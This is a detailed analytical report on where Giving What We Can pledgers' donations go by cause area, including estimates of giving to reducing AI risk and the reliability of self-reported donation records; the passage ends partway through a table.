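# Where Giving What We Can pledgers' donations go, by cause area

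## What do pledgers promise, and how are their donations recorded?

Giving What We Can is a charity that asks people to promise a share of their income, usually a tenth, to the charities they think do the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, founded it there in November 2009 with Will MacAskill, also a philosopher, and Bernadette Young, Ord's wife. At first it aimed to fight poverty in developing countries. It was an early part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most. Giving What We Can now recommends charities and funds in three cause areas: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It also runs a donation platform, a website where anyone can give to those charities and about fifty others.

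### Pledgers and totals

In mid-November 2026, Giving What We Can's home page, *Ordinary people can do extraordinary good*, showed 11,471 people with a 10% Pledge and $604 million in donations. The organisation's *A powerful community of effective givers* reports another 1,819 people with a Trial Pledge, which is a smaller or shorter promise. That makes about 13,300 pledgers in total.

According to the home page, $396 million of the $604 million was given under a 10% or Trial Pledge. The remaining $208 million probably came mostly from people who use the platform but have never pledged, though it may also include gifts from companies that pledge a share of their profits.

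In March 2026 the organisation's history page, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Giving What We Can History*, credited 12,168 members with $346 million. Compared with the pledge total, that figure shows ordinary growth. The $604 million figure from eight months later is a different total, so comparing it with the $346 million would wrongly suggest an increase of about a quarter of a billion dollars.

| Date | Gifts under a pledge | Whole community |
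|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | | $378 million |
| October 2024 | $260 million | $419 million |
| March 2026 | $346 million | |
| June 2026 | $370 million | $568 million |
| November 2026 | $396 million | $604 million |

The community page showed both totals in October 2024, when Giving What We Can counted 9,226 people with a 10% Pledge, and in June 2026, when it counted 11,028. Giving What We Can did not say what its April 2024 and March 2026 figures covered, so their columns here are inferred from where they fit. In April 2024 it credited "9,602 members" with $378 million, but in March 2026 nearly the same sentence gave $346 million. A running total falls only if someone corrects it, and the one large correction on record, for $96 million of misreported giving described in Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes*, dates from 2023, before either figure. Most likely the sentence once covered the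 whole community and now covers only pledges.

Neither column rises suddenly. The whole-community total grew by $185 million in the 25 months to November 2026, or a little under $90 million a year, which is close to the "over $80M" a year in Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. Several pledgers now give a million dollars or more, and their gifts are part of the growth. But a few very large gifts don't explain it well, because the evaluation found that donors in the $10,000 to $100,000 bracket account for the largest volume.

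Older announcements often lead with the amount people have pledged rather than the amount they have given. The University of Oxford (2022) reported that the community had pledged $2.5 billion and had so far donated a little over $250 million. The gap was proportionally wider in the year to June 2015, when new members pledged $170 million and members reported giving $3.4 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2014* (2015). The pledged sums include future giving over whole careers, so only money already given can be broken down by cause.

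### The promise

People who take the 10% Pledge publicly commit to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations they believe can "most effectively use it to improve the lives of others" (Giving What We Can, *The 🔸10% Pledge*). Those with savings or property can add a percentage of their wealth. People who take a Trial Pledge choose a percentage of at least 1% and a period of six months to five years. The Further Pledge, which 22 people have taken, is a commitment to give away everything above a chosen allowance.

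The pledges are not legally binding. Giving What We Can describes them as "enforced solely by your own conscience" and accepts that resigning is the best choice for some people. Pledgers may also give less in one year and make it up later, or pay into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets donors set aside money for charity now and choose the recipients later. So even a conscientious pledger's donations in a given year may not add up to a tenth of that year's income.

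Giving What We Can publishes recommendations, but pledgers choose the recipients themselves. The organisation's *Can I report donations to any charity using the Pledge Dashboard?* requires only that they sincerely believe the charity is among the most effective at improving lives. The records therefore include many charities that the organisation's researchers have never recommended.

Reporting is voluntary too. In a yearly giving review, the organisation reminds pledgers to enter their donations and income. Those who prefer not to are asked only whether they have kept the pledge. It encourages fuller answers because it wants to know whether people follow through and to estimate how much extra money charities receive because of its work. A duty to report would fit poorly with a promise that rests on conscience, and some pledgers see little point in the paperwork. In *Announcing our 2026 strategy*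 (2026), Giving What We Can concedes that recording does not offer pledgers "enough value" and that it can directly see the donations of only about 30% of them.

### The change of November 2014

For its first five years, the pledge covered only giving to help people in developing countries. In 2011, its text committed people to giving to organisations that "fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014, the wording changed to helping "people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". In November 2014, after several months of consultation, Giving What We Can removed the reference to developing countries so that people could join even if they thought they could do more good by doing something other than fighting extreme poverty.

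Some critics of the idea argued that almost any morally serious person agrees that helping the very poor is valuable, but that animal welfare and far-off catastrophes lack this common-sense support, so the organisation would lose credibility by tying itself to them. The staff replied that effective altruism needed one standard commitment, and that separate pledges for separate causes would split the community.

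This change affects comparisons between early and later years differently for each cause. Before November 2014, gifts to animal charities could not count towards the pledge, so a tiny share for animals in the early data partly reflects the rule. Gifts to prevent catastrophes sometimes could count, at least under the wording of early 2014, because a pandemic or a war would also harm people in developing countries, including people not yet born. Some members reasoned this way and gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. A tiny share for catastrophic risks is therefore better evidence of what members wanted, but it is still imperfect, because people who cared mainly about those risks had less reason to join a poverty pledge.

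The membership changed at the same time, as 589 people took the pledge in the year to June 2015, more than doubling the total to 1,118. It is unclear how many of them joined because of the new wording. The organisation found the benefits of the change hard to gauge, and it traced much of that winter's surge to a student event in Cambridge, which it credited with 83 new members. It had also proposed to let existing members choose whether to move to the new text, so the old restriction may have held for some of them well after 2014. Any shift in the breakdown between 2014 and the 2020s therefore reflects both the new rule and the new members, and the totals alone cannot separate their effects.

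### From a gift to a line in the data

Donations made through Giving What We Can's platform appear automatically on the donor's Pledge Dashboard, the personal page where pledgers track their giving. The platform carries only charities that meet the organisation's inclusion criteria. Pledgers who give directly to a charity have to enter the gift themselves, and they can add the charity to the database if it is missing.

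A pledger can log such outside donations one at a time or as a single recurring entry. In *How do I view my pledge progress or report donations*, Giving What We Can asks pledgers to update a recurring entry when the payments change or stop. If they forget, the record will be wrong. The $96 million error of 2023 came from one misreported recurring gift.

Giving What We Can's researchers assign cause areas later, to recipients rather than individual gifts. *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) describes a sheet in which the team categorised the charities and funds that received money, mainly to judge how effective they were. The previous evaluation examined only recipients of more than $500,000 and adjusted for the rest with a constant. Whitfield's team also classified a representative sample of the smaller recipients.

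One drawback of sorting by recipient is that every gift to the same charity gets the same label, whatever the donor intended. Donor-advised funds are a bigger problem, because if a pledger reports the payment into the fund but not the later grants out of it, the researchers have no final recipient to sort.

If the same woman had never pledged, the database would still record her platform gifts as non-pledge donations, but it would not record her direct gifts, because the dashboard is for pledgers. The data can therefore include pledge donations to any charity in the world, but only those non-pledge donations that go to options on the platform. A difference in cause-area shares between the two groups may reflect this restriction as much as the donors' priorities.

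Donors choose where their money goes. Giving What We Can forwards gifts made through its platform to the programme the donor picked, and gifts that pledgers report from elsewhere never pass through its accounts. It takes no fees from donors or from the charities it recommends. Its own operating budget, planned at about $4.2 million for 2026, is small compared with the donations it records. Unlike a foundation's trustees, who can vote to move grants from one cause to another, it can influence where pledgers give only through its recommendations.

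Giving What We Can's three funds, one for each cause area in which it makes recommendations, are a partial exception. Its *Donation platform* explains that the organisation pools the donations to each fund and allocates them to opportunities within that cause. These funds already draw a significant proportion of donations, especially from new pledgers. Donors who give to a single fund still choose the cause, and the organisation chooses only the grantees, so donors still determine the split between causes. Only one product, a bundle that divides a gift across all three funds, makes that choice for them.

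### The cause areas

*Global health and wellbeing* covers work against hunger, poverty and disease anywhere in the world, together with education, economic empowerment and mental health. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, is a typical recipient.

*Animal welfare* covers research, policy work and advocacy to improve animals' lives and change how people produce food. One recipient is the Animal Welfare Fund, a grantmaking fund. When Giving What We Can (2025) asked its staff where they were donating, Whitfield named the fund as one likely recipient of their own 10% Pledge donations.

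*Reducing global catastrophic risks* covers research and policy on large-scale dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, and natural or engineered pandemics. Past recipients include the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and current ones include the organisation's own catastrophic-risk fund. The category doesn't separate AI from other risks, so donations to a group that studies how to keep AI systems under human control are recorded in the same category as donations to a group that stockpiles protective masks.

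The platform sorts its remaining programmes under two headings. *Climate change* would include a rainforest charity such as Cool Earth. *Effective giving and effective altruism* covers outreach, fundraising and the founding of new charities, and a donation to Giving What We Can itself fits best there.

The published breakdowns do not always use these five headings. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* divides 2025 pledge donations into the three recommended cause areas and "Other", which presumably includes climate, effective giving and any donations the researchers could not classify. In the evaluation for 2020–2022, the nearest equivalent to catastrophic risks was "creating a better future", a label broad enough to include much else.

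## What do the published breakdowns show?

Global health and wellbeing received 65% of the pledge donations that Giving What We Can's researchers classified for 2020–2022, and 45% for 2023–2024. The researchers changed their method between the two periods, which may account for part of the fall. For the years before 2020 there are only amounts for particular charities, which give a much rougher picture.

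### Before 2020

Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* covers the 386 members who joined before 2014, 223 of whom recorded donations totalling $2,438,289. The review divides this money only by whether it went to a "top charity". Giving What We Can gave sixteen organisations this label, nearly all of which worked on poverty or disease. They included the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. The clear exception was the rainforest charity Cool Earth. Together the sixteen received $1,036,048, or 42% of the total.

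Top charities received 50% of donations in 2013, a higher share than in 2014. Donations to them still rose by about $120,000 in 2014, but donations to everything else rose more, from about $918,000 to $1.4 million. The 2014 figures also include $839,000 from people who joined during 2013. Without that money the total would have fallen, so the lower share in 2014 may reflect the newcomers' preferences more than any change of mind among earlier members.

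The remaining 58% includes any donations to poverty charities that were not on the list, such as Oxfam, so it should not be read as money for other causes. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), the "vast majority" of 2014 donations went to global health and development. That description gives no percentage and came eight years later, but it is consistent with the pledge, which was restricted to helping people in developing countries for most of 2014.

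The Oxford page also gives totals for a few recipients up to March 2022. Members had given $9.7 million to the Global Health and Development Fund run by EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, and $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. Another $5 million had gone to a fund run by GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, $4.8 million to GiveDirectly and $3.7 million to two deworming charities. Together these come to $31.8 million, about an eighth of the $250 million the community had donated by then. All of them are global health programmes, but they are examples, and the page gives no amounts for animal charities even though it calls animal advocacy a popular cause. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how donations are split between cause areas.

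### 2020–2022

Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) divided both pledge and non-pledge donations by cause. It classified only charities and funds that had received more than $500,000 over the three years. These received most of the money, but the percentages exclude the many smaller recipients.

| Cause area | Pledge donations | Non-pledge donations | Pledge, without "multiple or unknown" | Non-pledge, without "multiple or unknown" |
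|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human wellbeing | 65% | 43% | 78% | 61% |
| Improving animal welfare | 7% | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Creating a better future | 11% | 15% | 13% | 21% |
| Multiple or unknown | 17% | 29% | | |

The two right-hand columns are recalculated as shares of the money that the researchers could assign to a single cause. Human wellbeing, for example, had 65 of those 83 percentage points, or 78%. Vasco Grilo uses the same correction in *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* and gets 13.3% for "creating a better future". The correction assumes that the unassigned money was split in the same way as the rest. The true share for human wellbeing could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the unassigned money went to it, to 82%, if all of it did.

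According to the evaluation's summary, nearly 60% of donations from all donors went to human wellbeing, slightly under 10% to animals and slightly over 10% to a better future, with about 20% unassigned. Giving What We Can's working sheet for the evaluation lists $108.4 million in pledge donations and $53.0 million in non-pledge donations. Weighting the first two columns of the table by those amounts gives 58%, 9%, 12% and 21%, which is consistent with the summary.

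Non-pledge donors gave almost twice as large a share of their donations to animal welfare as pledgers did. If donations to the smaller recipients followed the same pattern, each group gave around $7 million to animal welfare, although pledgers gave twice as much overall.

This difference has at least three possible reasons, and only one is about what donors prefer. The pledge began as a promise to fight poverty, and people who made that promise may have kept giving to poverty charities.

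But the records also leave out direct gifts from people without a pledge. If people tend to give directly to famous health charities and use the platform for less familiar funds, the data will understate how much non-pledge donors give to health. In 2014, by contrast, the records probably made these donors look more devoted to poverty than members were, because the Giving What We Can Trust, an earlier channel for donations, passed money to top poverty charities. The trust moved $681,441 to them that year, and 82% of the people who used it up to mid-2015 had made no commitment to give.

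The third reason is that a few people can change the non-pledge figures substantially. Nine donors gave $18.2 million of the $53.0 million, about a third. That is more than twice the estimated non-pledge total for animals, so the preferences of two or three of these donors could account for the whole gap.

### 2023–2024

For the next evaluation, Whitfield and colleagues replaced the $500,000 threshold with a sample. They classified the 100 recipients that had received the most in pledge donations, which together accounted for 77.8% of the money. To represent the other 22.2%, they drew 30 of the remaining recipients at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection.

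The team first used this sample to estimate how much money went to highly effective charities. It counted a charity as highly effective if it was on Giving What We Can's platform, had a current recommendation from an evaluator such as GiveWell, or made an important contribution to effective giving. Among the top 100 recipients, 91% of the money met this standard, compared with 52% among the 30 randomly chosen recipients. Weighting these results by 77.8% and 22.2% gives an estimate of 82.5% for all recorded pledge donations. The difference between the two groups is a good reason to include smaller recipients.

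The breakdown by cause comes from the same data. The researchers left out payments into donor-advised funds and entries with no named recipient, such as "Total donations in 2023", and assumed that this money was split among causes like the rest. They used charity names as pledgers typed them, whereas the previous team tried to merge different names for the same organisation. They also excluded pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year on average.

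The exclusions greatly reduce the amounts. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* puts donations from pledgers and other donors at more than $80 million in 2024 alone. After the exclusions, Giving What We Can's published code for the evaluation gives totals for the two years of $66.9 million in pledge donations and $23.5 million in non-pledge donations.

Whitfield's report shows the amounts for each cause in charts. Grilo's *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* reports that 45% of pledge donations went to global health and wellbeing, and that 94% of that money went to highly effective programmes. Those programmes therefore received about 42% of all pledge donations. Since 82.5% of all pledge donations went to highly effective charities, about 40% must have gone to highly effective charities in other causes. Other causes received 55% in total, which leaves roughly 15% for charities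 in those causes that did not meet the standard.

The 40% covers animal welfare, catastrophic risks, climate change and effective giving together. The evaluation's text does not give a separate percentage for animal welfare to compare with the 7% for 2020–2022.

For non-pledge donations, the team classified the top 30 recipients, which received 93% of the money, and 30 others chosen at random. Pledgers spread their giving much more widely, and their top 100 recipients received a smaller share of pledge donations than the top 30 received of non-pledge donations. Nearly all non-pledge money, 99.7%, went to highly effective charities, but this mostly reflects the platform's selection. The team also left out an anonymous donor's $10 million gift to the Giving Green Fund, which supports work on climate change. If included, it would have made up about 30% of non-pledge donations.

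In the evaluation, the share of pledge donations going to charities that Giving What We Can itself recommended fell from 67% in 2020–2022 to 50% in 2023–2024. This may reflect changes in the recommendations rather than in donors' behaviour. The organisation had changed its research method and shortened its list from more than 20 charities and 10 funds in 2023 to five of each in 2024, so a pledger who gave to the same charity in both years could have followed the recommendations in 2023 but not in 2024.

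The 2025 evaluation also assesses pledge giving by cause. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) lists the sheet containing this classification among its supporting documents.

### Did pledgers turn away from global health?

Comparing 65% with 45% is misleading because the 65% is a share of all the money examined, including the 17% that the researchers could not assign to one cause. The 45%, for 2023–2024, excludes gifts with no identifiable recipient. Leaving out the 17% raises the 65% to 78%, which seems to be the closest match to the 45%. The fall is then 33 percentage points instead of 20.

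That correction may go too far. In 2023–2024, groups that promote effective giving had their own heading and counted towards the total. They had no heading in 2020–2022, and the researchers may have put some of them under "multiple or unknown". If so, the best starting point is between 65% and 78%.

The other category changes matter less here. "Improving human wellbeing" became "global health and wellbeing" but kept much the same content. "Reducing global catastrophic risks" replaced "creating a better future", and climate change now has its own heading. Moving a climate charity between these headings changes their shares but not the global health share.

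The new sampling method could explain some of the fall. Health charities like the Against Malaria Foundation attract big sums, so counting only recipients above $500,000 probably made global health look more dominant than it was. But even if no recipient outside the top 100 worked on global health in 2023–2024, global health's share among the top 100 would be 58%, still below the lower starting figure. That calculation assigns the whole 45% to the top 100.

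The old threshold was stricter than a top 100 cutoff, because the top 100 received a little under $500,000 each on average and many of them would have missed it. Even so, to raise global health's share from 45% to 65%, a threshold would have to remove 31% of all the money without removing any gifts to global health, and to reach 78% it would have to remove more than 40%. It is hard to believe that no global health gifts would be removed, because the pledge was originally about poverty and pledgers can report gifts to any small health charity.

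Pledgers who joined in 2023 or 2024 cannot explain the whole fall either. In Giving What We Can's data, people who had taken the 10% Pledge by the end of 2022 gave $28.5 million in 2023. If they gave the same amount in 2024, they supplied about 85% of pledge donations across the two years. Had they kept giving 65% of their donations to global health, the cause's overall share would have been at least 55%, even if later pledgers gave it nothing.

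A broader version of this explanation is more plausible. The 1,520 people who joined in 2022 were the largest annual intake up to 2024, and most of their recorded giving would fall in the later period. They could have changed the split between cause areas even if earlier pledgers kept giving to the same ones.

The effect of excluding the largest donors is harder to test. The ten largest gave 27% of all pledge donations in 2020–2022, so if similarly large donors strongly favoured global health, excluding them from later figures would lower its share by several percentage points.

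In 2023–2024, 40% went to highly effective charities outside global health, which is the strongest evidence of a real change. In 2020–2022, animal welfare and "creating a better future" together received 18%, or 35% if everything under "multiple or unknown" is added. Other causes therefore seem to have gained ground even if global health got none of the unassigned money, though the 2020–2022 figures leave out the smaller recipients.

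Global health's share appears to have fallen both because it received less money and because everything else received more. Pledge donations averaged about $26 million a year in 2020–2022, excluding the ten largest donors, and about $33 million a year in 2023–2024, excluding people who gave more than $1 million a year. If the published shares hold for these smaller groups, donations to global health fell from between $17 million and $21 million a year to about $15 million, while donations to everything else rose from between $6 million and $9 million to about $18 million.

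These estimates are rough and don't adjust for inflation between 2022 and 2024, which would make the drop for global health somewhat larger. But on any of these assumptions, giving to other causes rose by more than giving to global health fell. Pledgers as a group probably gave a smaller share to global health, mostly because they gave much more to other causes.

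## How much goes to reducing AI risk, and has the share grown?

Giving What We Can's breakdowns have no separate line for AI, so we can only work out limits on how much pledgers could have given to reduce AI risk.

### What each year's category contained

The catastrophic-risk category includes AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the AI part covers technical research to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and policy work on how companies and governments develop and use them. The organisation used to call the whole category "Safeguarding the long-term future", but renamed it to fit the causes and charities it now recommends.

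The 2020–2022 breakdown had no heading for climate change, although Giving What We Can was still recommending climate programmes in 2023. These programmes fit most naturally under "Creating a better future", and people who discussed the figures on the Effective Altruism Forum took the category to include them. Whitfield gave climate its own heading for 2023–2024.

If the older category included climate, the share of donations going to AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons together could have grown while the published percentage stayed the same, because the newer category leaves climate out. Either way, AI's share could have risen while the category's fell, or fallen while the category's rose.

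### The limits for 2020–2022

Recipients in the "Creating a better future" category received 11% of classified pledge donations in 2020–2022, so AI work could have received at most 11% through them. Another 17% went to recipients that work on several causes or whose cause is unknown. If all of that had also gone to AI work, the total would be 28%. Recorded pledge donations came to $108.4 million over the three years, so the upper limits are about $12 million and $30 million.

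The true share is very unlikely to be near 28%, because that would mean pledgers gave almost nothing through these recipients to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. But both limits leave out smaller recipients, so neither includes gifts to small AI safety groups.

One commenter on the forum guessed that the category was "probably majority AI", judging by the organisations that received the money, but gave no calculation. If that is right, AI's share was between 5.5% and 11%, or about $6 million to $12 million over the three years.

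### Funds that pledgers can use

Giving What We Can recommends funds instead of individual charities for reducing AI risk, because the field changes quickly and donors find it hard to judge results. From late 2023 until 2026 it relied on two funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which both covered other risks as well as AI.

EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which focused on AI but also supported biosecurity and community building around protecting the long-term future. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists three of its grants to individuals: $62,150 to test debate as a way of supervising AI systems, $6,000 to review research on how models learn from examples in their prompts, and $27,450 to explore neglected subjects such as digital sentience. The first two grants went to AI safety and made up about 71% of the total, but three examples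 are too few to show how the fund spent its money overall.

The Emerging Challenges Fund belonged to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes its own grants. Longview's list of the fund's 2024 grants, which total $1.29 million, gives a rough AI share. Six European civil society organisations received $733,000, or 57% of the total, for work on the EU's AI Act. The share rises to 84% if you also count in full the grants for placing technical experts in government, for advice on biosecurity and AI together, and for talks between the United States and China. The remaining $210,000 paid for work on non-nuclear deterrence.

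Donors who didn't want to choose between these funds could give to Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund, which split its money equally between them. Assuming the Long-Term Future Fund spent at least 70% of its money on AI, roughly 65% to 90% of donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund went to AI work.

Other options have a different mix. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a catastrophic-risk fund that Giving What We Can no longer recommends but still offers on its platform. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists six recent grantees, two of which worked on AI and three on pandemics. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, by contrast, spends everything on AI safety.

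Both recommended funds announced their closure in 2026. EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. A donor who switches to the new fund will therefore give a larger share to AI, but their recorded cause area will stay the same.

Giving What We Can does not yet recommend the new fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can cannot rely on its evaluation of the old one because the team and scope have changed. It is evaluating Longview's nuclear weapons fund in 2026 and plans a wider set of evaluations for early 2027. Some donations received from October 2026 will probably wait for those results. If Giving What We Can recommends the nuclear fund first, less of the Risks and Resilience Fund's money may go to AI for a while, even if donors give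 for the same reasons as before.

### Has the share grown?

The breakdowns do not show that giving to reduce AI risk has grown, or even that giving to the broader catastrophic risks category has. The category's share was 11% for 2020–2022, but neither the text of the 2023–2024 evaluation nor the summary of the 2025 one gives a percentage to compare with it. Changes in headings and sampling would also make a comparison less reliable.

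In 2023–2024, 40% of pledge donations went to highly effective charities outside global health. The share going to reducing catastrophic risks could therefore have grown well beyond 11%, but any of the other causes in that 40% could have taken most of the increase outside global health.

Giving What We Can dates each payment from the Risks and Resilience Fund, which opened in November 2023, so these payments offer a narrower test. The totals below are by calendar year, with approximate conversions into dollars.

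| Year | In dollars | In pounds | In euros | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $297,000 | £84,000 | | $0.4 million |
| 2025 | $897,000 | £240,000 | €71,000 | $1.3 million |
| 2026, to July | $257,000 | £109,000 | €51,000 | $0.5 million |

Payments roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. In the first seven months of 2026 they were about $0.5 million, down from about $0.7 million in the same months of 2025. Part of that fall is due to timing, because the fund pays out donations months after receiving them. The payments also include money from platform users who haven't taken a pledge. Even in 2025, they were under 2% of the more than $80 million that donors and pledgers record in a year.

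The Emerging Challenges Fund also had a strong 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports that the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors by mid-November. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports just over $3.5 million in grants since August 2022, an average of less than $1 million a year. The Risks and Resilience Fund had given the Emerging Challenges Fund around $600,000 by October 2025, so adding the two funds' figures together would probably count some money twice.

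Giving What We Can's recommendations are the best-documented possible cause of this growth. In November 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explained the decision to recommend that fund and to give it half of the new Risks and Resilience Fund's budget. Giving What We Can had created the Risks and Resilience Fund because donors often weren't sure how to choose among several recommended funds. Some of the new fund's early growth may therefore be money that donors would otherwise have given directly to the Long-Term Future Fund. If so, total giving to reduce AI risk rose by less than the table suggests.

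New recommendations are a poor explanation for the jump from 2024 to 2025. According to *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can evaluated no catastrophic-risk grantmakers in 2024 and continued to rely on the same two funds. It still had not re-evaluated them a year later, when *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed them among the next priorities. However, the community was growing faster. Giving What We Can found that new 10% Pledges rose by 24% in 2025 and new Trial Pledges by 43%, which would bring more money to every cause without changing AI's share.

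Pledgers who become rich by working at AI companies could have a much larger effect. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, mentions that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took the 10% Pledge as a student. Moore expects a new wave of wealthy donors but is unsure whether or when their money will arrive. The 2023–2024 breakdown would miss much of it, because it excludes anyone who gave over $1 million a year on average. AI wealth is a reason to expect pledgers' giving to change, but there is no evidence that it has caused a change so far.

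### Effective giving as a whole

Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, also estimates where donations go across more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money for highly effective charities. Catastrophic risks received about 30% of the total in 2025, up from about 20% in 2024. The total grew from about $1.2 billion to about $2 billion, so the amount for these risks rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million. Moore calls this a rough look at the data, made with help from the AI model Claude.

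The overall percentage is weak evidence about pledgers, because two organisations account for about 80% of the money. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker funded mainly by the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, directed about $1 billion in 2025, around half of it to reducing catastrophic risks. GiveWell directed about $490 million, all to global health. A decision by Coefficient Giving's staff can therefore change that percentage more than thousands of pledgers can.

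Without those two organisations, the catastrophic-risk share fell from about 30% to about 20%. The total for the remaining organisations grew from about $340 million to $490 million, so catastrophic risks received roughly $100 million from them in both years. Funding for other causes grew, and climate change's share reached about 20%. Nearly all of the overall increase for catastrophic risks must therefore have come from Coefficient Giving.

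Even this smaller group is a poor guide to pledgers' giving, because Founders Pledge directed about $180 million of the group's money and Giving What We Can directed about $30 million. Moore's figure for Giving What We Can also leaves out gifts that pledgers make directly to charities.

### Could the small category matter most?

In *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can*, Vasco Grilo argues that donations to "creating a better future" probably do most of the good that comes from pledgers' giving, even though they made up only 13.3% of the donations with a known cause.

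Grilo calculated Giving What We Can's impact counting only that 13.3%. Grilo's reason was that the rest may do good or harm overall, since saving lives, for example, increases the human population, which also affects farmed and wild animals. On this basis, Giving What We Can generated about $12 for the category for every dollar it spent in 2020–2022. Grilo got about $49 when counting donations to all causes and using the organisation's own discount rate and adjustment for effectiveness.

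The argument can hold even if donations to other causes also do good. Grilo cites Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. The category receives 13.3% of the money, so it provides more than half of the total value if its donations do more than about 6.5 times as much good per dollar as the others. At 10 times it provides about 60%, and at 100 times about 94%.

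AI's share would be smaller than that. If half the category's money went to AI, and every dollar in the category was equally effective, AI work would account for about 30% of the value at the lower ratio and 47% at the higher one.

Everything then depends on the ratio, which nobody can measure directly. Giving What We Can concedes that the evidence for catastrophic-risk work is weaker than for its other causes, because no one can test whether a project has prevented an extinction. Grilo's high estimate of what extra money achieves in this field is more than nine times the low estimate. A high ratio also usually depends on giving great weight to people who may live in the far future. One reader rejected this in a reply to Grilo, arguing that actual people matter more than possible ones.

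Grilo also applies the 13.3% to donations that pledgers have yet to make. This assumes that people who pledged in their twenties will keep roughly the same split between causes until they are 65, and that Giving What We Can influences donors to every cause equally. If people who worry about AI would have given just as much without a pledge, the organisation deserves less credit for their donations. Grilo lists this among the questions that most need study.

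Giving What We Can avoids choosing a ratio by counting a dollar to any highly effective charity equally in its evaluations, whatever the cause. In an exchange with Grilo in September 2026, Whitfield defended this as largely practical, but accepted that anyone with a definite view about which causes matter would find the organisation's impact smaller than its published figure.

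## How far can self-reported data be trusted?

Errors in the records distort the split between causes only when they affect some causes more than others. If every pledger forgot to record a tenth of their gifts to each cause, the total would be too low but the shares would still be right. The effect of each weakness therefore depends on how much money it involves and where that money probably went.

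### Pledgers who record nothing

Whitfield's evaluation for 2023–2024 found that only about 30% of people are recording donations five years after taking the 10% Pledge. Most of the drop comes early. In Giving What We Can's calculations for that evaluation, 63% of people who pledged in 2011 recorded a donation in their first year, 33% in their sixth and 30% in their thirteenth. In its 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can found that attrition is faster than it had estimated, but that pledgers who stay give more over time.

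Pledgers who don't report their donations distort the recorded shares only if they are still giving. In that case, the records contain too little from people who joined long ago, many of them when the pledge covered only poverty, so global health's true share would probably be higher than the recorded one.

Whitfield's team surveyed 825 pledgers to check how accurate the records were. Of these, 475 had recorded nothing for 2023, and only 48 of the 475 answered. Twenty confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year, and 28 said the record was wrong. The 23 who supplied a figure reported giving an average of about $4,760.

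Whitfield estimates that if those 48 people were typical, almost $25 million in donations would be missing from the 2023 records. Recorded pledge donations that year came to about $28 million, excluding the very largest donors. The estimate seems to apply the average gift of those who gave to every pledger who hadn't reported donations, even though 20 of the 48 had given nothing. Averaging the unrecorded donations over all 48 gives about $2,800 each, or $15 million across all non-reporting pledgers.

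Whitfield found the $25 million implausible and followed up with 50 of the people who had recorded no donations and had not answered the survey. The team emailed all 50, then contacted 25 of them again on LinkedIn. Six replied that they had given nothing. Two more said they had given but named no amount, so Whitfield left them out of the analysis. Whitfield concluded that donors are much more likely to respond, and that the share of donors among nonrespondents is much closer to 0% than to 45%. If no nonrespondents gave, only about 5% of the pledgers who recorded nothing donated in 2023, and about 40% of all active 10% pledgers did.

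Six replies are weak evidence for this conclusion, and Whitfield doesn't have high confidence in it. The difference from the first survey is statistically significant only because the two vaguer replies are left out. If both people count as donors, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Some pledgers may also give without opening the organisation's emails. Still, Whitfield's correction is probably in the right direction, because pledgers who have broken their promise may be less willing to reply than those who have kept it.

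A pledger can also give nothing in one year without abandoning the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up said they meant to give later or had lacked income in 2023, and the pledge requires no donation from someone with no income. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that readers of Giving What We Can's website would assume far more pledgers were giving than actually are. The organisation replied that it counts people who have taken a pledge and has no reliable estimate of how many keep it.

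### How much giving is missing?

Whitfield estimates that pledgers gave $114 for every $100 they recorded. This recording coefficient of 114% combines 118% for most pledgers with 102% for a small group of major donors, whose records were much more accurate. The 118% is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 115%, based on the survey of 825 people about their donations in 2023, and a fifth goes to an estimate of 129%, based on the same survey's answers about all donations since pledging. For the 2023 estimate, Whitfield's team grouped respondents by how much they had recorded, estimated the average error in each group, and scaled it up to all pledgers in that group.

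| Recorded for 2023 | Pledgers | Total recorded | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,274 | $0 | $1.48 million |
| Up to $5,000 | 1,726 | $2.97 million | $2.18 million |
| $5,000 to $25,000 | 929 | $9.68 million | –$0.16 million |
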